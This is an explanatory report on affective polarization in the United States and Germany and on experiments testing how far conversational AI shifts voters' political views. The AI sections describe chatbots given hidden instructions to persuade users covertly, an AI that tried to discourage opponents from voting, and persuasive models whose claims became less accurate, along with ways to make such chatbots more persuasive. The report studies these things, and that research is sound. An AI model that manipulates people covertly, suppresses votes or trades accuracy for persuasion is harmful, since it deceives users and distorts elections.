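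Some of this dislike may come from fear for democracy or minorities rather than tribal hostility. Leininger and colleagues report that voters' policy views move further apart after a radical right party wins seats in parliament.

This complicates the case for proportional elections. They encourage parties to share power, which goes with warmer feelings between parties, but they also make it easier for a radical right party to win seats. Under American election rules, a similar movement has to take over one of the two main parties.

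### The United States and Germany

After 2000, affective polarization rose by 9.3 points per decade in the United States and fell by 2.4 in West Germany. Several of the candidate causes differed between the two countries:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Main parties' relations | Moved apart from the 1970s onward | Hostile in the 1970s, closer since |
| Elections | Winner-take-all throughout | Largely proportional throughout |
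| National government | No coalitions between the main parties | Center-right and center-left governed together in 2005–2009, 2013–2021 and again from 2025 |
| Television news | Fox News from 1996 | Large public broadcasters throughout |
| Radical right | No major separate party | AfD founded in 2013, in parliament from 2017 |

Income inequality grew in both countries, so it is a poor explanation for why polarization rose in one and fell in the other. Unemployment fell steeply in both during the 2010s. Relations between the main parties worsened where polarization rose and improved where it fell, which fits the findings on elite polarization and coalitions. But the two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

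Part of the contrast between Germany and the United States also comes from where the data begin. The West German surveys start in 1977, and *Political Polarization in Germany 2025* (Vorländer, Herold and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1970s as a time when a reformist camp and a conservative one seemed irreconcilable. Leininger and colleagues point out that the United States had unusually low polarization in the decades after the Second World War. Polarization therefore had more room to fall in Germany and to rise in the United States. But these starting points can't explain why the two countries were still moving in opposite directions after 2000.

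Hudde's *Is Germany politically divided?* uses polls of more than 700,000 Germans between 1977 and 2020. Feelings between the supporters of most pairs of parties stayed the same or became warmer. Conservatives in particular grew closer to the Social Democrats and the Greens. The chance that two randomly chosen voters support different parties rose from about 60 percent in the 1970s to over 80 percent, so Germans increasingly had to get along with people who voted differently.

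The exception was the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical right party. Supporters of every other party strongly rejected it, and their rejection grew over time. AfD supporters disliked the other parties less than those parties' supporters disliked the AfD. Hudde called this a "90:10" divide because the AfD had won about a tenth of the vote in 2021.

That description is now out of date. The AfD won about 21 percent of the vote in February 2025, and Daily Sabah's *Far-right AfD’s alarming surge to top of German polls in 2025* (2025) reports that it led national polls later that year. Because the weighted thermometer gap gives larger parties more weight, the AfD's growth can raise Germany's polarization score even if nobody's feelings change.

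Feelings also seem to have changed. Vorländer and colleagues surveyed 4,384 Germans in February 2025 and asked how warmly they felt toward people on each side of various issues. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap in warmth toward the two sides had grown since 2022 from 4.4 to 5.4 on immigration and from 4.5 to 5.2 on climate policy. Supporters of the AfD and the Greens were the most hostile to people who disagreed with them. More than 81 percent of Germans considered their society divided.

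The survey took place around a federal election, and the researchers think the campaign probably contributed to the increase. They also asked about people with opposing views rather than parties, so their figures don't continue the older series. Other recent data also suggest that dislike is common. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German foundation close to the center-right, found that 87 percent of people rejected more than one party at least somewhat. DW's *Study* (2025) describes another survey in which most Germans supported democracy and worried about the AfD's rise, so some of the hostility toward that party may reflect concern for democracy.

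Germany avoided the American pattern of two large camps that increasingly loathe each other, but developed a deep divide between the growing AfD and everyone else. The other parties' long refusal to form coalitions with the AfD may have contributed to both outcomes. It pushed those parties to work together, which tends to make their voters warmer toward one another, but left AfD supporters out of that warming.

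### Does hostility have the same consequences everywhere?

Hostility between parties may do more harm to democracy in some countries than in others. In 2022, researchers tested this with about 18,000 people in Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They told some participants that supporters of their favorite and least favorite parties had a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. A comparison group did not do this exercise.

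The exercise made people warmer toward supporters of their least favorite party by about 10 points out of 100 in Britain, 7 in Poland, and 3 to 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. In the United States, the increase was about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Warmth stayed almost the same in France, Spain and Brazil.

Across the nine countries combined, people who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid political opponents or discriminate against them. They also more strongly supported everyone's right to vote and the disliked party's right to take part in elections. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, at least one attitude toward the political system improved, such as support for opponents' democratic rights or, in Sweden, for compromise. The exercise mostly had no such effects in the United States, and some attitudes worsened in Italy.

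The researchers suggest that American attitudes may have hardened after so many years of conflict. If so, countries where hostility is newer may still be able to protect democratic norms by reducing it, and may have more to lose if it grows. But listing similarities hardly changed Americans' feelings, so the exercise was a weak test of what would happen if those feelings did change. In Brazil, people became slightly more supportive of democratic norms without becoming any warmer toward their opponents, so the exercise may affect support for those norms in some other way. The experiment also measured only immediate effects. It can't show that greater hostility would weaken support for democratic norms, because a second exercise, in which people listed differences between the parties' supporters, failed to make them more hostile.

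### How institutions could change the effect of a technology

Most of these causes work through organizations that decide how to use a technology. A German party that may need the Greens as a coalition partner has a reason not to fill social media with attacks on them. An American party gains less from restraint because it doesn't need the other party to form a government. A public broadcaster and a partisan news channel can post very different clips from the same debate on the same platform. Even unemployment and immigration have different political effects depending on whether a party blames someone for them.

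Institutions and technology may jointly explain rising polarization. If American parties and news channels had more to gain from posting angry material than their German counterparts, social media could have increased hostility more in the United States even if people in both countries used it equally. That would be a form of amplification, but researchers comparing countries would count it as a difference in politics.

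## How far can conversational AI shift political views in different countries?

Conversational AI can shift political views by several points on a 100-point scale, and the size of the shift varies by country. In the best comparison so far, short chats before national elections moved Canadians and Poles more than three times as far as Americans. This may be because Americans knew the candidates better or were more firmly attached to a side, but three countries are too few to separate these explanations from several others.

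### One experiment in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants first rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100. In the United States, 0 meant full support for Kamala Harris and 100 full support for Donald Trump. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI that argued for one candidate or the other. The AI received the person's preference and instructions to stay respectful, use facts and tailor its arguments. The American chats had three rounds of messages and took about eight minutes. Afterward, participants rated their preference again.

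Americans who had talked to the pro-Trump AI then averaged 45.55, and those who had talked to the pro-Harris AI averaged 42.67, adjusted for where they started. The effect is the 2.88-point gap between the two groups. The table compares it with the effects in the other countries.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
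| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Time before the election | About two months | One week | Two weeks |
| Gap between the groups (points) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 95% interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Gap when the AI avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The main Canadian and Polish gaps are based on the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose AI had no restrictions on how it could argue. The other participants talked to restricted versions.

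The two AIs pushed in opposite directions, so each moved people by only about half the gap. In Canada, one AI moved people 4.6 points toward Mark Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved people 5.2 points toward its candidate.

In the United States, the AI mostly changed the minds of people who opposed its candidate. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters less. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives the shift as 1.5 points, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* quotes Czarnek as saying 2.3. Both outlets report that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

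The AI also encouraged Americans who supported its candidate to vote and tried to discourage everyone else from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points on another 100-point scale, but opponents' did not measurably fall.

Voting intentions followed the same pattern as preferences. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney AI were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who talked to the opposing AI. The equivalent difference for Harris in the United States was 3.1 points.

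### Why did Americans move less?

The American interval doesn't overlap with the other two, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that Harris and Trump were very well known and that American media saturate voters with information about them. Someone who has already heard most of the arguments has less to learn from a chatbot. Carney, by contrast, had become leader of his party only weeks before the Canadian election, and Karol Nawrocki was a historian who had never held elected office.

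An experiment in Massachusetts supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues had about 500 people discuss a ballot measure to legalize certain psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 who started without extreme views, those whose AI argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those whose AI argued against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward legalization compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. So people in a highly polarized country can still change their minds a great deal. But psychedelics were less familiar than Trump and also less tied to a party, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

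Polarization could make persuasion harder in two ways. People who dislike the other party may refuse to consider its candidate regardless of the arguments, or they may suspect the chatbot of working for the other side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Trust also seemed to matter in Canada, where Lin and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people who trusted AI more shifted their views more.

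Americans had firmer views of the candidates. A statistical model based mostly on their ratings before the chat explains 94 percent of the variation in their ratings afterward, compared with about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. However, either partisan loyalty or long familiarity with Trump could explain this.

Poland doesn't fit the polarization explanation well. Its two main political camps have fought bitterly for two decades, and the expert ratings described earlier show polarization rising mainly in eastern, central and southern Europe. If polarization made voters hard to persuade, Poles should have shifted their views about as little as Americans did, but they shifted as far as Canadians. Americans can also be persuaded on some partisan issues. In Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, AI-written messages changed people's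 attitudes even toward an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

Timing probably doesn't explain the difference. Voters usually become more settled as an election approaches, so the Canadians and Poles should have been harder to persuade than Americans who still had two months to decide. But American campaigns start so early that voters there may already have been settled by then.

The American effect was smaller partly because of how the experiments were designed. About half of the American chats were about the candidates' personalities instead of their policies, and these were less persuasive. The published estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for policy chats and 2.0 for personality chats. The American experiment also used a different AI system, built around OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran in the summer of 2024, while the others took place in the spring of 2025. *The Levers of Political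 Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about a third more persuasive than one from August 2024. If the Americans had discussed only policy, with an AI that was a third more persuasive, the gap might have been about 5 points. This is a rough guess, since it applies a British result about policies to American views of candidates. Even then, the American effect would be half the size of the others.

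Any feature that the United States has and the other two countries lack would fit the results equally well. Telling the explanations apart would require running the same experiment in many countries, with both famous and obscure candidates in each. Existing research is little help because most large experiments took place in the United States or Britain. The Polish results do show that the effect also occurs outside English-speaking countries.

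The results also don't fit the simplest version of amplification, in which AI has the largest effects in the countries that are already most divided. But changing which candidate people prefer doesn't necessarily change how divided they are.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki AI even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Telling the Polish AI not to personalize its arguments made much less difference, reducing the gap from 9.9 points to 8.4, a drop that could be due to chance.

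Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for an average of nine minutes. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation, so the figures measure the effect of a single AI, unlike the gaps in Lin and colleagues' study. On average, the AI moved people 9.4 points toward the view it argued for.

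The researchers then varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
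| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personalizing the arguments | +0.4 |

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o comes from post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. This difference was larger than the predicted gain from using a hundred times more computing power.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without asking a large AI company for access or obeying its rules.

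Personalization, which many people fear most, had little effect. Telling the AI about a person's existing views, age or party never added more than 1 point. Telling it to use storytelling or appeal to the person's moral values was also less effective than telling it to provide information, and some of these techniques did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little, but in their study conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. That study was much larger, so it could detect smaller differences, and its chatbots had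 up to ten turns to add information.

Estimates of how AI compares with human persuaders have changed too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2023 review by Huang and Wang, who found that early AI systems were about as persuasive as people on average. The 2026 study, by Hackenburg and others, then compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. For discussions of British policy, the AI's advantage was:

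- 8.2 points over ordinary people recruited online
- 5.6 points over the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 5.9 points over professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers
- 4.6 points over elite debaters, including four world champions

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They still wrote only 54 words per reply, in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching helped a little at most, and the AI still won by 4.1 points.

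When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage and was exactly as persuasive as they were. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Among both humans and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

This makes it unlikely that AI persuades through some special rhetorical trick. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so they can't be sure that the number of claims was what mattered. More claims might persuade because each one adds something, because one happens to suit the listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong.

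Information may also matter less when the goal is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions and donate money to political causes. According to the later comparison with human experts, that research found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action, and that AI's effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated. A chatbot good at changing someone's mind about a tax may therefore be poor at getting them to campaign against it.

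### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots were often the least accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate overall. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use plenty of facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at first, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

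Falsehoods don't seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

That is only slightly reassuring, because people can't tell true claims from false ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

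In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the AIs that supported the more right-wing candidate were less accurate. The difference was about 22 points out of 100 in the United States, 6 in Poland and 3 in Canada. Rand suspects the models picked this up from the internet, where right-leaning claims are more often inaccurate.

Another AI system scored the chatbots' claims, and it could have been biased against Trump. On a separate set of news articles, its ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers more than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Groups with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans also mostly agreed with its ratings of the chatbots' claims.

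More seriously, the scores seem to mix falsehood with one-sidedness. A passage praising Harris's honesty and another praising Trump's integrity both scored 0 out of 100, partly because the AI fact-checker considered them biased. Opinions like these are hard to call true or false. The American gap may therefore partly reflect how the AIs argued, especially about personality, rather than how many facts they got wrong.

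### How long do the effects last?

Most of the effect disappears within months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month later and estimated that they had kept about 34 percent of their change in candidate preference, or 25 percent if everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original view.

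The American estimate depends on the method used to calculate it. It comes from checking whether the people who moved most during the chat were still furthest from their starting point a month later. A simpler method compares everyone who talked to the pro-Harris AI with everyone who talked to the pro-Trump AI. After a month, that gap had shrunk to 26 percent of its original size, or about three quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The first method is better at detecting a small lasting effect, but it assumes that people moved only because of the chat, which is a fairly safe assumption over eight minutes. Even so, the experiment did not clearly show a lasting difference in which candidate people preferred.

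*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on the people who could still be reached had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. So a single chat has a small lasting effect on people's policy views, and anyone trying to change a country's politics would probably have to talk to people repeatedly, or just before they vote.

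### From paid surveys to real politics

These experiments probably overstate what a chatbot would do in an ordinary campaign. The participants had agreed to join a paid study, and most voters would not choose to spend 9 or 14 minutes debating policy with a machine. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which is some evidence that payment isn't the only thing that keeps people talking. But they had chosen to join a survey, and people who avoid politics altogether might close the window immediately.

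Each participant also heard from only one side. In a real election, a Canadian might talk to both a pro-Carney chatbot and a pro-Poilievre one. If the two effects simply added up, she would end up about half a point closer to Poilievre, even though each chatbot had moved her by about 5 points. AI would then matter most where one side had a better model, reached more people or controlled the chatbot that everyone already used.

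Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results could understate the danger of a chatbot that hides its purpose. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the AI was also very persuasive. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much disclosure matters.

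Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that people outside an experiment meet many conflicting messages and can ignore any source they choose. If so, how many people a chatbot reaches and how long they listen may matter more than whether it moves a willing listener by 3 points or 10. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a field experiment closer to these conditions.

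## Has AI persuasion moved opinion outside experiments?

Nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion moved public opinion much outside experiments, although small effects could easily have gone unnoticed. In the most realistic test so far, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks changed people's views about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation. Few conversations with chatbots concern politics, and most voters ignore texts from campaign chatbots.

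### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it in the summer of 2026. People spent the first four weeks getting used to it, with tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

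- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI).
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The covert chatbot was supposed to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject they liked.

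| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views of UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on UBI (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the argument, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked about UBI in seven weekly surveys during the study. None showed a clear effect, and there was no sign that the effect grew over time.

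### Why was the covert effect so small?

The covert chatbot often had no chance to make its argument. The researchers had expected it to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. They then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, 40 percent of the group never saw UBI mentioned. It came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen it partly because it relates to everyday worries about money and work. Other issues would have given the chatbot fewer chances. Only 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform were about immigration, and 0.04 percent about abortion.

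This explains part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of getting the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Fading probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have read a remark about UBI weeks before the final survey. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, twice the covert effect on people who got the argument. This calculation probably overstates the role of fading, because many of the covert arguments came in the last three weeks.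 Still, the covert effect seemed larger, at 0.10 SD, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the day before the survey. These people may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The argument itself was also much weaker, because a passing remark in a conversation about something else leaves out most of the information that makes chatbots persuasive. Repeating the remark didn't seem to help. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.8, but their views moved by about the same amount.

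The AI models could certainly persuade people. In another group of people, a single open conversation about UBI with one of the same two models moved views by 0.56 SD for one model and 0.82 SD for the other. Hidden instructions could also work when people were already discussing the relevant subject. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly told it to be positive about social media with some people and balanced with others. The positive version moved views by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

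### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment tested one policy, in one country, on one chatbot service. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work even less well on a more partisan issue or in a prominent election, because people's views would be firmer. They also recruited an unusual group, since fewer than one in 1,500 of the 4.97 million voters they invited ended up in the experiment.

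But a determined company could do more than the researchers did. It could train its model to be persuasive instead of just giving it instructions, or favor one side across many subjects. It would also have years to influence people who already rely on its chatbot, while the participants had used theirs for a month and knew they might see persuasive content. The researchers canceled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

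Velez and colleagues argue that a company can't easily make covert persuasion stronger without getting caught. Even their restrained chatbot made people slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were 0.11 to 0.13 SD. But people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and sent it about as many messages. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether real customers would keep using it.

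Outside auditors might be a stronger deterrent than customers. A chatbot can persuade people only through what it tells them, so auditors could ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers become more political.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

People give a chatbot an opportunity to persuade them when they ask it about politics. About 10 percent of people now use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news.

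Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Reuters Institute's annual report, said on the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that weekly use of chatbots for news was 14 percent in South Korea and 4 percent in Britain, the lowest figure in the survey. Use had grown most in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, where more people already got news from social media. It had stagnated in the United States. Most of the large persuasion experiments took place in Britain and the United States, so researchers know least about the effects of chatbots in the countries where people are taking them up fastest for news.

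The Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots for news more in countries where they trust chatbots more, and that this relationship was stronger than for social media. Overall, 20 percent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 44 percent of chatbot users.

People who use chatbots for news differ from typical voters. Among people extremely interested in news, 19 percent used chatbots for it weekly, compared with 7 percent of those not very interested. Weekly use was also higher on the political extremes, at 16 percent of very left-wing people and 15 percent of very right-wing people, partly because they tend to follow the news more. They probably also have firmer views, which would make them harder to persuade.

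The potential audience for AI persuasion includes more people than those who use AI for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of any AI system across six countries rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year. Someone who uses a chatbot only for work could still ask it about a tax proposal.

Some people ask chatbots directly for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which rival to support. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

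Such requests seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of them, and about 25 conversations (0.01 percent) included a request for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. If every user had 20 conversations that week and nobody discussed elections more than once, about one user in ten would have discussed them and one in 500 would have asked for a recommendation. More people may have asked in the following weeks, before the midterm elections in early November.

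### Elections from 2023 to 2025

Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators warned that AI would flood voters with convincing fakes. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed what happened and concluded that politicians and mainstream media had mattered much more than AI. They collected counts from several countries:

| Election | What researchers counted | How much involved AI |
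|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24 messages |
| Britain | Viral fakes and disinformation made with AI | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral fakes and disinformation made with AI | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |

In South Africa, the few AI-generated videos that circulated were mostly crude and easy to recognize. Candidates in Argentina's 2023 election used AI mainly to make campaign images faster, and they usually labeled the results or made them too absurd to fool anyone. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording went viral in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. His pro-Russian rival won, but Simon and Altay note that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread, which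 could explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that in the 2024 American election, AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Old photographs with false captions were enough to mislead them.

Indian campaigns embraced AI most openly, using it to translate speeches in a country with more than 22 languages and to make videos of dead politicians endorsing living ones. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reports that they also sent voters personalized videos on WhatsApp. Santosh Thota, whose company sold such tools, said Indian candidates and voters had responded well, but that he had seen much less interest in the United States and Europe.

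These counts are good evidence that there was no wave of AI fakes. They are much weaker evidence about conversational AI, because nobody outside the company can see what a chatbot tells someone in private. Fact-checkers may also have missed some AI-written text, which is harder to recognize than a fake video.

### Chatbots in the 2026 American midterms

By 2026, some American campaigns were using chatbots to talk with voters. Before that year's Wisconsin Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted voters and offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Taylor won easily, Wisconsin Public Radio reports, but the lopsided result makes it impossible to know whether the assistant helped. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots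 as one more way to make voters feel listened to.

Most voters contacted by campaign chatbots don't reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Vector Political, which runs similar chatbots, told WNYC that 5 to 10 percent of people responded and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchanged ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

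A low reply rate greatly reduces the effect of even a very persuasive chatbot:

share of targeted voters persuaded = share who reply × share of those who change their minds

Suppose that 1.7 percent of targeted voters reply and that the chatbot changes the minds of 10 percent of those who do. It would then persuade 0.17 percent of targeted voters, so a campaign that texted a million people would win over 1,700 of them.

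Ten in 100 is a generous assumption. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, voting intentions differed by 3.1 percentage points between people who talked to AIs supporting opposing candidates. With that figure, the campaign would win over about 500 people in a million, even if the effect lasted until election day. The number would be smaller if only people who had long conversations changed their minds. Most of the voters who reply may also already support the candidate.

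By the same formula, a chatbot with a reply rate of 1.7 percent would have to change the minds of 59 percent of those who replied to win over 1 in every 100 targeted voters. If 10 percent replied, it would need to persuade only 10 percent of them. Campaigns would therefore gain more from getting voters' attention than from using a slightly more persuasive model. Simon similarly argues that getting attention is harder than being persuasive.

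In a very close race, 0.17 in 100 targeted voters could still decide the result. If they switched directly from one candidate to the other, the margin among targeted voters would move by 0.34 percentage points, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

### What do people think of AI outreach?

Campaigns that use chatbots may also annoy the voters they contact. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they considered important. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether people would talk to a human or an AI chatbot.

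In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than the human, more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and less beneficial. It also made them trust the organization behind it less and want to avoid the campaign in future. They had similar objections to outreach that was openly meant to persuade, whoever conducted it.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that these attitudes could limit how widely campaigns can use automated persuasion. However, they did not find the same clear penalty for AI on the sixth outcome they measured, people's willingness to take part in the conversation. Disapproval may reduce trust in a campaign without making people much less likely to reply. Participants only read descriptions of the outreach, and someone who objects to campaign chatbots in principle might still answer one that texts a useful reminder about polling hours, especially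 if the campaign doesn't make clear that it is a chatbot.

The study can't show whether people elsewhere feel the same way. Thota's account of enthusiasm in India suggests attitudes may differ, but he was selling the technology.

### Do election results show that AI had no effect?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were very persuasive in real life, we should see the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

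This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same election would have gone without AI. If the ads won Republicans 1 point while a late shift in public mood cost them 5, they would finish 4 points below their polls, just as they would if the ads had done nothing and the shift had cost them 4. The polls would also already include any effect from before the pollsters' last interviews, so comparing them with the election result would not reveal it.

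The spending figure is also less informative than it looks. Simon and Altay put spending on the whole 2024 American election cycle at more than $15 billion, so $187 million is only about 1 percent of the total. Many AI-generated ads presumably replaced ads that campaigns would otherwise have made with actors and film crews, so what matters is whether they worked better than ordinary ads, which an election result can't show. The AI-generated ads also don't respond to viewers, so they are a poor test of conversational AI.

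Tadepalli's other main example is covert propaganda from foreign governments. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five operations that had used its models, none of which had gained much of an audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

Tadepalli's argument is stronger for large effects. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, even imperfect data would probably have revealed it, for example through unusual gaps between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but leaves room for subtle ones. If a chatbot shifted a tenth of all voters toward one party, the change would be hard to miss, especially if it happened in several countries, but a four-point polling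 error would hide a shift of 0.17 voters in 100.

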